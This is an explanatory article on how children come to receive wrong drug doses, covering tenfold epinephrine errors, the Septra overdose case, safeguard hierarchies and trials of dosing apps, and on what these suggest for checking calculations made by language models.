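# Catching numerical errors by language models: what medication safety for children can teach

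## The calculation, the safeguards and how a check is measured

Doctors usually dose drugs for children by body weight. An adult in cardiac arrest gets 1 mg of epinephrine (adrenaline) regardless of weight. For a child, someone has to calculate the dose, often in a hurry, from the child's weight, a dosing rule and the strength of the solution at hand. A misplaced decimal point or the wrong ampoule changes the dose by a factor of ten. The three main safeguards in hospitals are to relieve staff of the calculation, to have a second person check it, and to install software that warns when a dose is out of range.

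Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do the same kind of calculation and also make numerical errors. Researchers have tested medication safeguards in trials and field studies, so medication safety is a reasonable place to look for ways to catch those errors. Whether the lessons transfer depends on why each safeguard works for people and whether models fail at the same points as people do.

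A dosing error occurs when someone orders, prepares or gives a dose that differs from the correct dose by more than a stated tolerance. A tenfold error is a dose ten times too large or too small, usually because of a misplaced decimal point, an extra or missing zero, or a mix-up between concentrations.

### One dose, worked through

Take a twelve-month-old child who weighs 8 kg and whose heart has stopped. Martínez-Serrano, Ruiz-Rojo and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, put 105 nurses in Spain through this case with a manikin. The rule for the first drug is in the American Heart Association's *Pediatric Cardiac Arrest Algorithm* (2025), a one-page flowchart for resuscitation teams: 0.01 mg of epinephrine per kilogram, into a vein or bone, up to a maximum of 1 mg. So:

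0.01 mg/kg × 8 kg = 0.08 mg

A syringe measures volume, so the nurse also needs the strength of the solution. The flowchart specifies 0.1 mg/mL:

0.08 mg ÷ 0.1 mg/mL = 0.8 mL

*Analysis of an Intervention for Emergency Medical Services Personnel* (Hansen, Walker-Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) lists the same dose as 0.1 mL/kg. This shortcut gives 0.8 mL in one multiplication, but it works only for this one strength.

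Epinephrine also comes at 1 mg/mL. If the nurse draws 0.8 mL from that ampoule, the syringe holds 0.8 mg, ten times the dose. (The right volume would have been 0.08 mL, a very small amount to measure.) Labels used to make the mix-up easier by giving strengths as ratios, with 1:1,000 meaning 1 gram in 1,000 mL (1 mg/mL) and 1:10,000 meaning 0.1 mg/mL. The two ratios look much alike in small print without the comma. The US drug regulator, the FDA, removes them from such labels in its notice *Single Entity Injectable Drug Products*. According to the notice, most of the error reports described someone picking the 1 mg/mL product instead of the 0.1 mg/mL one. Nurses still make mistakes with concentration. In the Spanish simulation, 22 of the 105 nurses prepared epinephrine at a strength other than 0.1 mg/mL, and 14 of those 22 made it too strong.

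The review *Epinephrine in Neonatal Resuscitation* describes a trial in 68 children in hospital whose hearts had not restarted after one standard dose of epinephrine. Half then got another 0.01 mg/kg and half got ten times as much, 0.1 mg/kg. Circulation returned in 20 of the 34 children on the high dose and 21 of the 34 on the standard dose, but none of the high-dose children survived, compared with 4 of the others. Four survivors is a small number to draw conclusions from. A French registry study, *High dose of epinephrine does not improve survival of children*, cites a review of three paediatric trials in which survival to discharge ranged from 0 to 20% on high doses and from 0 to 12% on standard ones. The evidence that the larger dose does not help in cardiac arrest is stronger than the evidence that it kills.

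### Five places to go wrong

The example has the same five steps as most calculations that end in an action: obtaining the inputs, choosing the rule, converting units, doing the arithmetic and acting on the result.

The inputs to the dose calculation are the child's weight and the strength of the solution. A child who weighs 8 kg weighs about 17.6 pounds. If someone types 17.6 into a field meant for kilograms, the dose will be 2.2 times the correct one, even if every later step is right.

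Choosing the right rule takes more knowledge than it seems to. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*, a review, gives two rules for epinephrine: 0.01 mL/kg of the 1:1,000 solution into muscle, or 0.1 mL/kg of the 1:10,000 solution into a vein. Both come to 0.01 mg/kg. Using the volume from one rule with the solution from the other gives the 8 kg child ten times too much or ten times too little. The route can also be wrong when the milligrams are right, and redoing the multiplication would not reveal that error. Ro (2025), in *Wrong-Route Errors Associated With Epinephrine to Treat Severe Type I Allergic Reactions*, describes reports from Pennsylvania in which staff ordered or gave epinephrine for an allergic reaction by vein when it should have gone into muscle. One likely contributor is that staff give other drugs for the same reaction by vein at the same time.

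Dosing rules also change. According to the French registry study, the European and American guidelines once allowed repeat doses of 0.01 to 0.1 mg/kg. At that time, 0.8 mg was a permissible second dose for this child. Someone who remembers the old guideline can calculate correctly and still arrive at ten times the current dose. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), an audit of a widely used test of medical calculation, found a similar problem in language models, which sometimes recall a different version of a clinical formula from the one the test uses.

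Nursing students get unit conversions wrong far more often than arithmetic. Wennberg-Capellades, Fuster-Linares and colleagues (2022), in *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses?*, went through 863 exam exercises step by step. Students got unit equivalences wrong in 37.7% of the exercises that called for them, and the arithmetic wrong in 7.8%. In about a third of the exercises where the researchers could judge it, students failed to check that the answer was realistic. Because these were exams, with no patient and no second person checking the work, the results are a better guide to where calculations fail than to how often children get a wrong dose.

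The remaining errors occur when someone carries out the result. *Need for Clear Instructions and Proper Syringes* (2026), a consumer safety alert, describes parents told to give their child 0.1 mL of sirolimus, a drug against transplant rejection. The number on the prescription was right, but they mistook the 1 mL mark on the syringe for 0.1 mL and gave ten times the dose every day until a follow-up visit. The wrong epinephrine ampoule also belongs here, at least when the person calculated for one strength and then picked up the other.

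Mistakes at different steps can produce the same wrong dose. The 8 kg child gets 0.8 mg if someone slips a decimal place, uses the old 0.1 mg/kg rule, or draws the correct volume, 0.8 mL, from the strong ampoule. In the last case, the order and the worked calculation contain no error, so a checker who reads only those will pass them.

Researchers who test language models divide the work in much the same way. Krohn-Grimberghe lists extracting the values from a patient's notes, recalling the formula, and doing the arithmetic with its unit conversions, and points out that an error at any step carries through to the answer. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), the test under audit, assigns each wrong answer to the earliest step that failed, which hides any later errors. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) is stricter and counts a case as correct only if the formula, extracted values, arithmetic and final answer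 are all right. Checking every step matters because small failure rates add up. If each of five steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 95% of calculations would be correct.

The model's job ends when it has written a number, so none of these three schemes covers the last step, in which a person or another piece of software acts on that number.

### How a language model produces a number

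A language model is a large network of numerical weights. A company trains it on text, adjusting the weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The model produces "0.8 mL" this way, piece by piece from left to right. Nobody has programmed the rule that 0.08 divided by 0.1 is 0.8, so a correct answer comes from something that training has built inside the model.

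*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. People commonly explain addition this way, but the explanation did not match the model's computation. So anyone who checks a model's written working should keep in mind that the number may have been produced another way. Newer models write out long intermediate steps before answering, which often improves the answer, though the steps can still mislead.

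The way a model splits numbers into pieces of text, called tokens, also matters. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe how some models split numbers into single digits while others have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, had models from 2025 add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and sorted the mistakes. In most of them, the model had either shifted one of the numbers sideways by a few places before adding, or carried a 1 where it should not have or failed to carry one where it should. A shift of one place resembles a misplaced decimal point. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, a pattern that would be very unusual in a person. Because doses are short numbers and those models are no longer the newest, the results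 help explain how such errors arise but are little guide to how often they occur today.

*Description of a clinical decision support tool with integrated dose calculator* (Higi, Käser and colleagues, 2021) describes PEDeDose, an ordinary dosing program that Swiss children's hospitals use. The user picks the drug, the condition and the route, then enters the child's age and weight in separate fields, with a dedicated control for the weight unit. The program checks whether the weight is plausible for a child and prompts the user to confirm anything unusual. Then it applies a fixed formula and converts milligrams into millilitres for the chosen product. A calculation tool is software like this, which applies a fixed formula to inputs from a person or a language model.

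A calculation tool always gives the same output for the same input, so its makers can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it. But a wrong entry in its dosing table produces a wrong dose for every child it applies to, so two experts independently review each new entry in PEDeDose. A language model's errors are less regular. Nusrat (2026) ran five models twice on the same questions from *MedPhysBench*, a test of the calculations that medical physicists do in radiotherapy and related fields. Depending on the model, 51 to 90% of the questions it failed once were failed again, so some of the errors disappeared on a second try. However, a model can find a child's weight in a rambling clinical note, while the dosing program needs somebody to fill in a form.

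Models can also write a short program and run it, which blurs the distinction. Bie and colleagues found that a model with this ability did addition far more reliably. Its remaining errors came when it didn't run a program or copied the program's answer incorrectly.

### Measuring a check

Any check, whether by a pharmacist, software or a second model, can miss a real error or flag a correct value. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct values that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because flagging every value would give a detection rate of 100%.

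The person who receives an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alarm is real. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that point at a real error. It depends on the two rates above and also on how common errors are among the values that reach the check:

positive predictive value = (error rate × detection rate) / (error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate)

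Suppose 1,000 doses reach a check and 10 of them are wrong. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 9 of the wrong doses and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms, or 15%, are real. The rest waste time, even though the check's detection and false-alarm rates are both quite good.

Nusrat's results show the same effect with a real checker. Twelve models judged a colleague's calculations, half of them correct and half with one planted error. In a worksheet check, the model saw the colleague's working; in a result check, it saw only the final number. In result checks, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 149 of 150 planted errors and 6 of 150 correct results, so 96% of its alarms were real. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, 20% of its alarms would be real. This assumes that the rates at which it flags errors and correct results stay the same when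 errors become rare, which nobody has shown.

Small samples can also mislead. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms in 150 correct results, which gives a calculated positive predictive value of 100% at any error rate. But 150 cases are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of 2%. Where 1% of calculations are wrong, Nusrat's cautious lower bound for the model's positive predictive value is 28%.

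Detection rates also depend on which errors the tester plants and on the tolerance. Over half of Nusrat's planted errors changed the result by more than 20%, and large errors are easier to catch. In the Spanish simulation, 51.5% of the doses that nurses prepared without the app were wrong if any deviation counted as an error, and 18.5% if only deviations of 25% or more counted. Error rates from studies with different tolerances are therefore not directly comparable.

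### Four views

There are four views to test against the evidence, and the 8 kg child helps to tell them apart.

One safeguard is to remove the calculation, so that neither a person nor a language model has to produce the number. With the app in the Spanish trial, the nurse enters the child's weight and reads off how much to draw up. Somebody still has to enter the right weight and pick up the right ampoule.

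Another safeguard is an independent double check, in which a second person repeats the whole check without hearing the first person's answer. The equivalent for a language model would be a second model or a separate program. The obvious weakness is the shared error, a mistake that the check misses because author and checker both make it. For example, if both remember the old guideline, both will arrive at 0.8 mg.

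A third view is that a check should warn when the result falls outside preset limits, without a second calculation. How well this works depends on the type of limit. The tenfold dose of 0.8 mg is below the 1 mg maximum, so a limit on the total dose would miss it and only a limit per kilogram would catch it. Nusrat tried a crude version that flagged any result outside the middle 95% of correct answers for that type of question. It caught 37% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct results.

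The last view is that the strongest models now calculate so well that checks should focus instead on the inputs, the choice of rule and what people do with the answer. Four of Nusrat's twelve models scored between 99.3 and 100% when they did the calculations themselves. Of their nine answers marked wrong, Nusrat found that five contained real errors, including three radiation doses that were ten times too large or too small.

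## Why children receive wrong doses

Estimates of how often hospitals make mistakes with children's medicines vary enormously, and much of the variation comes from how researchers count. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (2026), the broadest recent meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers 61 studies from 29 countries or regions. It estimates that at least one error occurs in 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administrations (occasions when someone gives a drug). About 54% of the children experienced at least one error while researchers were observing them or reviewing their records.

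These figures cover all medication errors, so the rate of dosing errors is lower, although they are the most common kind. The figures are also averages of studies whose results vary widely. One American study found errors in 0.54% of prescriptions, while one from India found them in 65.6%. Error rates for administrations ranged from 3.2% to 89.9%. The researchers caution that their averages describe overall trends and are not precise estimates for any particular hospital. They also found more prescribing errors in studies conducted since 2013 (32%) than in those from 2000 to 2012 (18%), which could reflect worse prescribing or better detection.

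In a landmark American study, Kaushal and colleagues (2001) examined medication errors among children on medical, surgical and intensive care wards in 1999. They combined staff reports with a review of orders, administration records and charts, and found 616 errors in 10,778 orders, or 5.7%. Most of the errors that could have hurt a child occurred when the drug was ordered.

*Medication prescribing errors in a pediatric inpatient tertiary care setting*, a study from Saudi Arabia, found errors in 56% of 2,380 orders. That is ten times Kaushal's rate, but the prescribing was not necessarily ten times worse, because studies define errors differently. Some count an order as wrong if the prescriber's name or the child's weight is missing, while the Saudi researchers counted omissions only of the dose, route or frequency. Reported rates can differ even for the same study. The 2026 meta-analysis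 lists the error rate in an American intensive care study by Potts as 39.1%, while the Saudi paper lists it as 3.4%, presumably because they counted different things.

### What each way of counting misses

Staff reports give the lowest error rates. At one large British children's hospital, staff reported 195 medication errors in just over five years, about one for every 662 admissions. The meta-analysis includes a French neonatal unit where anonymous reporting found 4.9 errors per 100 admissions, and a Chinese intensive care unit where a review of patients' records found 310 per 100. The wards differ, so the method cannot explain the whole gap. But staff reports include only the errors that somebody recognises and decides to write down.

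Reported error rates depend heavily on how errors are detected. *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborns, and 54% of them reported fewer than five medication errors a year. Observers in a Malaysian neonatal unit found errors in 68% of the administrations they watched. In the Italian survey, units that allowed anonymous reporting had about three times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, and units with an electronic reporting system had nearly five times the odds. Anonymity is unlikely to cause errors, so people probably report more when reporting is easy and safe. This is why the meta-analysis left out studies that relied only on voluntary reports.

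Reviewing charts catches errors that nobody noticed at the time, but only if they left a trace in the record. If a nurse drew the right volume from the wrong ampoule, someone would have to be watching to catch it. In an Australian study, observers followed 5,137 administrations to children and found errors in 37%, about a quarter of them potentially serious. The rate for intravenous injections was 77.4%. Observation is expensive, however, and people may work more carefully when they know they are being watched. Computer records allow much larger samples, and an American intensive care study used them to cover 238,540 administrations. It has the lowest administration error rate in the collection (3.2%), probably because it could count only what the computers had captured.

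Most of these errors do no serious harm. Massenzi and colleagues cite rates of 4% for serious harm and 0.4% for death. The absolute numbers can still be large. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* cites a British review covering 1993 to 2000, with 81 incidents, at least 1,144 affected children and at least 29 deaths. A wrong dose was the most frequent type of error.

### Tenfold errors in Toronto

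Error reports are a poor guide to how common errors are, but they help explain how an error happened because someone has written down the events. Doherty and McDonnell (2012), in *Tenfold medication errors*, reviewed every medication report that staff at a Toronto children's hospital filed in a voluntary database over five years. Of 6,643 reports, 252 described tenfold errors, about one a week, or one for every 1,600 days that a child spent in the hospital. Twenty-two of the reports described harm to a patient.

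Morphine was the drug most often involved, and heparin, which prevents blood clots, was also near the top. The leading drug classes were opioids, antimicrobials and anticoagulants. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012), a commentary on the study, almost 30% of the errors were underdoses. The true share could be higher, because when a child who gets a tenth of the intended morphine stays in pain, staff may blame the illness before they suspect the dose.

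Doherty and McDonnell distinguished the causes of an error from its enablers, the conditions that let it happen or get through. Frequent causes included miscalculated doses, badly written decimal points, confusion over zeros, and wrong programming of the pumps that deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. Enablers included intravenous drugs, the pumps themselves and handwritten orders. Almost as many tenfold errors got through with electronic ordering as with paper orders. Staff also overrode warnings on the pumps or programmed several pumps at the same time, and urgent situations made errors more likely.

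Pharmacists intercepted nearly half of the errors, but more than a third arose when a nurse was giving the drug, too late for a pharmacist or an ordering system to catch them.

The figure of nearly half probably overstates the share of errors that pharmacists catch, because catching an error is one of the main reasons to file a report. In *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues found that staff at a Mexican hospital intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that began in a prescription. Of the wrong-dose errors, 94.8% continued through the later steps. The patients were children starting chemotherapy, so the result may not hold on an ordinary ward, but it is a reason not to assume that someone will catch an error at a later step.

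### How a dose goes wrong

In three quarters of the Italian neonatal units, doctors worked out doses by hand or with a pocket calculator, and only 21% of units used dosing software. Manual calculation can go wrong in many ways, and the size of an error is often a clue to its cause.

**Weight.** When a dose is calculated from a child's weight, an error in the weight changes the dose in the same proportion. Children's recorded weights also go out of date faster than adults' do. A baby typically doubles its birth weight in about five months, so a dose based on birth weight would then be half what it should be. In an emergency there may be no time to weigh the child, so someone has to estimate the weight.

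A weight in pounds that is mistaken for kilograms rarely looks odd. An 8 kg baby weighs 17.6 pounds, and 17.6 kg is an ordinary weight for a child of four or five, so a pharmacist who has never seen the patient has little reason to question it. ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, advises hospitals to record weights only in metric units and to set their scales to metric by default.

**Milligrams and micrograms.** A milligram is a thousand micrograms. The 8 kg baby's epinephrine dose can be written as 0.08 mg or 80 micrograms, and someone who misreads the second as 80 mg makes a thousandfold error. That dose would take eighty 1 mg ampoules, so the error has a fair chance of being noticed. Misplacing one zero in the conversion, which gives 800 micrograms, is much harder to notice because a single ampoule contains enough for that dose.

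**Dose per kilogram and total dose.** If someone enters a total dose into a field that expects a dose per kilogram, the software multiplies it by the child's weight. The resulting dose is eight times too large for an 8 kg baby and forty times too large for a 40 kg teenager. Entering a dose per kilogram as a total dose produces an underdose by the same factor.

**Dose per day and dose per administration.** Dosing guides for children often give the total for a day, which staff must split into separate doses. If a child should get 320 mg a day in two doses and a nurse gives 320 mg each time, the child gets double the intended amount. A notorious case of this kind involved an adult, Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the Boston Globe. According to PSNet, a patient safety site of the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, her doctor ordered 4 g of a chemotherapy drug per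 square metre of body surface "over four days", meaning 1 g per square metre each day. Staff gave the full 4 g per square metre on each of the four days, and Lehman died three weeks later, in 1994.

**Concentration.** Confusing two strengths of a drug, as with the two epinephrine ampoules, makes the dose wrong by the ratio between the strengths. This can also happen at home, because paracetamol drops for infants can be five times as strong per millilitre as the syrup. A parent who confuses the two can give five times the intended dose, or a fifth of it, without making an arithmetic mistake.

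Decimal points and zeros are the classic source of tenfold errors, and Patient Safety Solutions lists many ways these errors happen. A handwritten "U" for units looks like a zero. A fax machine drops the decimal point from 72.2 mg, which becomes 722 mg. (The commentary suggests asking whether including the 0.2 mg was worth the risk.) Someone writes 5.0 instead of 5, and the next reader sees 50. On many pumps the zero, the decimal point and the confirm button are close together, so one finger can hit two keys. A key that sticks or is pressed twice turns 8 into 88, which is an elevenfold error.

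These slips also occur in newborn care. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analysed 21 reports of medication errors from a neonatal intensive care unit. Eleven had enough detail to identify the mechanism, and six of these described decimal errors, three in the order and three in programming the pump. Five of the decimal errors gave ten times the intended rate and one gave a tenth of it. In other cases staff mixed up the rates of two infusions, or entered a dose in milligrams as a rate in millilitres per hour.

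Interruptions and time pressure make all of this more likely, though it is hard to say by how much. The large American intensive care study found an association between administration errors and calls to nurses' mobile phones. In the meta-analysis, the pooled estimate for night shifts was 1.5 times the odds of an error, but the uncertainty ran from less than half to more than five times, so it is unclear whether they matter. The clearest association was with the route. Drugs given into a vein had nearly seven times the odds of an error compared with drugs given by mouth. Staff have to dilute them, draw them up and set a rate, and can make a mistake at each step. Children on three or more drugs had about twice the odds of an error of those on one or two. These associations don't prove causation, since sicker children get more drugs and more of them into a vein.

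### Why a tenfold overdose can look normal

With adults, the quantity of drug sometimes reveals a large overdose. PSNet describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The right dose was 4 vials. To give the wrong one, the nurse had to collect 32 vials from three dispensing machines and use two infusion bags. The patient died within minutes of the infusion. The nurse went ahead, but had several chances to notice the error while collecting and preparing so much drug.

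A small child's overdose may be too small in volume to look wrong. The 0.8 mL that overdoses the 8 kg baby with the stronger epinephrine comes from a single 1 mL ampoule and fits in the same small syringe as the correct volume. In the neonatal unit, someone programmed a baby's pump to deliver norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, at 0.3 mL an hour instead of 0.03 mL. Both hourly volumes are less than a tenth of a teaspoon.

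Staff also have no standard children's dose to remember. Staff on an adult ward see the same few doses of a drug again and again, so an unusual one stands out. On a children's ward, patients may range from a 3 kg newborn to a 60 kg teenager, and the correct doses of one drug may differ twentyfold. A tenfold overdose for a 6 kg infant is the right dose for a 60 kg teenager. A nurse can recognise the error only by relating the dose to the particular child, which means redoing the calculation at least roughly.

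### The Septra overdose

Even an obvious overdose can reach a patient. In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco for a colonoscopy. He was already taking one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. That evening he swallowed more than 38 at once.

Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, attended the hospital's meeting about the case, interviewed the people involved and made the case the core of his book, *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he gives the number of tablets as 39. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) gives 38.5, which looks like the exact number that Wachter rounded up. If the boy weighed 38.5 kg, an order for 160 mg per kilogram would come to 38.5 tablets, since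 each tablet counted as 160 mg.

The order went wrong at the entry screen, during a correction. Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that a pharmacist had asked the doctor to change the original entry to make the dose 160 mg. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the screen defaulted to the previous entry's unit, milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. The software multiplied correctly, but no calculation was needed because the boy's usual dose was one tablet.

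The software then displayed an alert, and the doctor dismissed it. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". This was bad advice, but understandable, because most of the alerts were trivial and the system had no way of marking the serious ones.

A second alert went to the pharmacist, who dismissed it as well. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says the pharmacist shared a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues, while alerts kept coming up for other drugs. The error was also easy to miss because the staff saw what they expected to see, according to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), which reports on a talk by Wachter. The pharmacy had asked for 160, and the screen showed 160, but in the wrong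 unit.

In earlier years a technician would have filled the order from a large jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway through and asked what was going on. UCSF had given that job to a $7 million robot. It packed the tablets as ordered, because its designers had built it to fill orders and nobody had set limits on what it should accept as a sensible order.

The remaining check was the nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, but saw that the head nurse was busy. The nurse wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The nurse also took the doctor's and pharmacist's approval as evidence that the order was right, without knowing how little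 attention either had given it. The boy, too, had reason to accept the dose, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

The nurse had one more check, the barcode scanner, and used it. The scanner compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order in the computer. It would have caught the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it did not check whether the order itself made sense. After the first tablet, it called for 38 more. In Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), Wachter says this ended the nurse's doubts. Safety researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to stop thinking once a machine has approved something. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), which discusses a dosing error in a toddler, lists it among the risks of electronic ordering.

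The tablets filled half a cup. Later the boy became anxious and mildly confused and said he felt numb all over. Then he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

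## The case for removing the calculation

Several people could have stopped the Septra overdose, and each had an understandable reason for letting it through. Specialists in medication safety regard telling staff to read alerts more carefully as one of the weakest responses to such a case, because people make slips however hard they try. They prefer to redesign the task so that the slip is impossible or nobody has to perform the step where it happens. For children's doses, that means having software do the arithmetic or supplying the drug in a form that requires less arithmetic.

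The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit affiliated with ECRI, has turned this view into a ranking of safeguards. The 2026 version, in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, places forcing functions at the top. These are design features that make the wrong action impossible or block progress until a condition is met. One example is a syringe for feeding tubes that does not fit onto a drip line, so nobody can inject its contents into a vein. Another is ordering software that won't let a doctor change the route for vincristine, a chemotherapy drug that is usually fatal if injected into the spine. A hard stop, which blocks an order for an excessive dose, works on the same principle.

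Barriers and fail-safes, such as tubing that closes by itself when removed from the pump, come next. Automation, such as barcode scanning, ranks below them. Standard drug concentrations, independent double checks and soft stops (warnings that the user can override) are in the middle. Rules, training and reference material are near the bottom, and reminders to be careful come last.

The reasoning is that training and reminders work only while people remember them and pay attention, whereas a syringe that doesn't fit still won't fit when staff are tired. The stronger measures also cost more and take longer to introduce, so ISMP recommends combining several levels.

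A dose calculator app is hard to place in ISMP's ranking, which puts automation near the top and subscriptions to drug information apps near the bottom. It resembles both, because it does the arithmetic reliably but only if somebody opens it. Even a highly ranked measure doesn't guarantee safety, since the barcode scanner in the Septra case helped convince the nurse that the overdose was correct.

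### What the ranking rests on

ISMP justifies the order of its list by human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, and cites no trials for it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007), most of the measures available at the time rested on expert opinion. Experts also disagree about the order. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* puts double checks in its weakest group and standardised equipment in its strongest, while ISMP puts both double checks and standardisation in the middle.

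Koeck, Young and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct test in *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors*, which applied a similar ranking from industrial safety to 20 studies in children's healthcare. Six of the seven studies that replaced equipment or built in a technical safeguard reported significantly fewer errors, compared with eight of the 13 that relied only on training, guidelines and similar measures. The difference is in the direction the ranking predicts, but with so few studies it could easily be chance. Seventeen of the 20 compared error rates before and after a change, without a control group.

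Training sometimes worked very well. On a German children's ward, a programme of a handout, an hour's teaching and a reference book cut the share of drug-handling steps with an error from 64% to 23%. In an intensive care unit, a similar programme cut it only from 57% to 50%. The usual objection to training is that its effects wear off. There is little evidence on this, because studies of training and similar measures typically collected data for four months, compared with 49 months for studies of technical measures.

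Hospitals tend to choose measures from the bottom of the ranking, whatever its merits. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* describes four clinical teams that studied the hazards in their own work and proposed 42 measures. Thirty-five were administrative, such as reorganising the ward or clarifying who does what. Only one was a forcing function, a prescribing program that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it.

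The ranking as a whole therefore has weak support. The evidence for taking the calculation away from staff is much stronger, because researchers have tested that idea in randomised trials.

### Apps that do the arithmetic

Most of these trials used drugs that flow into a vein continuously, since they require more calculation than a single injection. Suppose the 8 kg child's heart has restarted and the doctor wants norepinephrine at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The hourly dose is:

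0.1 × 8 × 60 = 48 micrograms per hour

If the syringe in the pump contains 6 micrograms per millilitre, the pump has to run at:

48 ÷ 6 = 8 mL per hour

Before that, the nurse has to make the solution by diluting a much stronger one, which takes another calculation and some careful measuring.

Siebert, Ehrler and colleagues (2017), in *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, tested PedAMINES, an app they had developed in Geneva. The nurse selects the drug, and the app shows how much to draw up, how to dilute it and what rate to set on the pump. Twenty emergency nurses each prepared two infusions for a manikin representing a 7 kg boy. They used the app for one and a printed rate table for the other, in random order.

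The nurses made errors in 14 of 20 preparations with the table and in none of 20 with the app. Two of the 14 had the right dose by luck, but others were dangerous, and the worst was a 53-fold overdose. In the first round, the app also cut the average time between the doctor's order and the start of the infusion from 391 seconds to 214. But 20 preparations are too few to establish that the app eliminates errors. If its true error rate were 10%, a run of 20 without an error would still happen about one time in eight.

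In larger trials, people using the app did make some errors, but far fewer than without it. *A mobile device application to reduce medication errors* (2019), hereafter the six-centre trial, followed 128 nurses in Switzerland.

In *A mobile device application to reduce medication errors*, nurses made errors in 96 of 128 preparations with the printed table (75%) and in 9 of 128 with the app (7%). Being unable to work out the dose without help counted as an error, which favored the app, because someone whose app shows the answer will rarely need that help. The benefit was similar for nurses with more and less experience, and in larger and smaller hospitals.

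In 2021 the app's developers published a further trial, with 150 paramedics from 14 Swiss ambulance services. Each prepared four emergency drugs for a simulated 18-month-old. Paramedics who worked in their usual way made errors in 63% of preparations, and those who used the app made errors in 6%. Without the app, the error rate ranged from 20% for the easiest drug to prepare to 100% for the hardest. With the app, it was between 4% and 7% for every drug, so the app helped most with the hardest drugs.

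Martínez-Serrano and colleagues found a smaller benefit in the Spanish trial of their own app, PEDIDOSIS. The 105 nurses each gave five doses. Of the doses prepared with the app, 26.4% deviated from the correct amount, compared with 51.5% of those prepared without it. For deviations of more than 10%, the figures were 15.5% and 36.2%. The comparison was realistic because nurses in the control group could use whatever they normally used, including tables, calculators and other apps. PEDIDOSIS did not save time. The median wait for epinephrine was about ten seconds longer with the app, though this difference could be due to chance.

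All four trials used manikins, and the teams that ran them had built the apps they were testing. Simulation is a sensible choice because it would be unethical to induce cardiac arrest in children to study nurses' mistakes. But the trials measured errors in preparing drugs, and it is still unknown whether the apps save lives.

### Why errors remain with the app

Dosing errors can persist even when an app calculates correctly. In the Spanish trial, 49 of the 70 wrong doses in the app group were of norepinephrine, which nurses had to dilute and infuse. All 53 nurses with the app set the pump to the correct rate, so most of the errors must have come from making up the solution, a step the app can describe but nurses have to do themselves.

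Many of these errors were probably small, since the typical norepinephrine solution was within about 2% of the intended strength. The trial also counted some mistakes twice, because nurses gave the second norepinephrine dose from the same syringe by changing the pump's rate, so a badly mixed syringe made both doses wrong. Still, 15 of the 265 doses in the app group were off by at least 25%, and nine of the 53 nurses prepared epinephrine at the wrong strength even though the app displayed the dilution.

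Practice might reduce these errors. The nurses had only about three minutes to get used to the app, and 62% had given no drugs in a child's resuscitation during the previous year, compared with 38% of the control group.

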